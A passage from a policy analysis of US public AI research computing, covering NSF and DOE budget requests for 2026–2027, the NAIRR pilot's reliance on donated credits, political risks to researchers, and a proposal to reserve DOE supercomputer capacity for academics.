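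For 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's main research account by 58% and its education account by 75%, and to increase the account that builds large facilities by 7%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. If Congress had agreed, NSF would have kept building large facilities while losing much of the money for the people who use them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* reports that Congress gave NSF more than double the amount requested, which left it 3% below 2025. DOE's research funding barely changed.

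Reports of a large increase for NAIRR in the same year are hard to confirm. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the agency's summary of its 2026 AI budget request, said only that the agency would "continue to support" the pilot and listed no separate amount for it. It also proposed cutting AI spending in the computing directorate, which runs the pilot, from $342 million in 2024 to $285 million.

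For 2027 the White House requested $655 million for AI across NSF, a third less than the $965 million in the agency's 2025 plan. NSF intends to move the national resource beyond the pilot stage within that smaller total. The administration has kept the name and the basic idea of a broad resource but has asked for far more money for large machines. Congress has protected NSF's wider research and teaching, but it has not given the resource a substantial budget of its own.

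### Complaints from both sides

Supporters of large runs can argue that academics still lack what Stanford asked for. The pilot gave many teams a little computing each, and Lambert said that such programmes do not produce breakthrough models. DOE will have enough GPUs, but for other purposes. The best reply is that the government has funded one concentrated effort directly, through the award to Ai2 for fully open models, and that Horizon will be available for a few other large projects. Both are well below the scale Lambert wanted.

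People who prefer broad infrastructure have the opposite complaint, that a website and a help desk cannot do much for a college with no one to teach the subject, and that $7 million a year will not put many advisers on campuses. After the June 2026 vote, Democrats on the House committee complained that Republicans had blocked efforts to include community colleges, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Defenders of the centre can reply that the pilot now reaches every state and, as Bruch argues, that connecting existing facilities is better than building isolated new ones, which is sensible as long as somebody keeps paying for the existing ones.

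Both sides should worry about the pilot's dependence on donors. A company can withdraw its credits when its own demand for chips rises, and a researcher halfway through a project would then have to stop or find other computing. Katie Antypas, who directs NSF's office for advanced computing, called the partners' contributions "critical" to the pilot's results. Donations helped NSF start quickly, but they are a poor basis for a service around which people plan five-year research programmes.

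Dependence on the government carries its own risk. Brandi Geurkink, who leads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that public computing programmes need safeguards to protect researchers from political influence as well as from companies. From April 2025 NSF cancelled many existing grants that officials considered too focused on diversity, including some on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. A team that loses the grant that pays its salaries can make little use of free GPU-hours.

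NSF requires the operations centre to set up a forum for the resource's users, who elect its chair and board. The forum can tell the centre what researchers need, but NSF still controls the money and oversees the centre. An independent panel to review cancelled allocations would protect researchers better and cost very little.

DOE could meet much of the demand for large academic runs without buying anything more. Setting aside 5% of Solstice for the national resource would give researchers the equivalent of 5,000 Blackwell GPUs. That is more than Horizon has, and probably more computing power than the task force wanted for the whole country. The CREATE AI Act would let DOE contribute this share but would not require it to.
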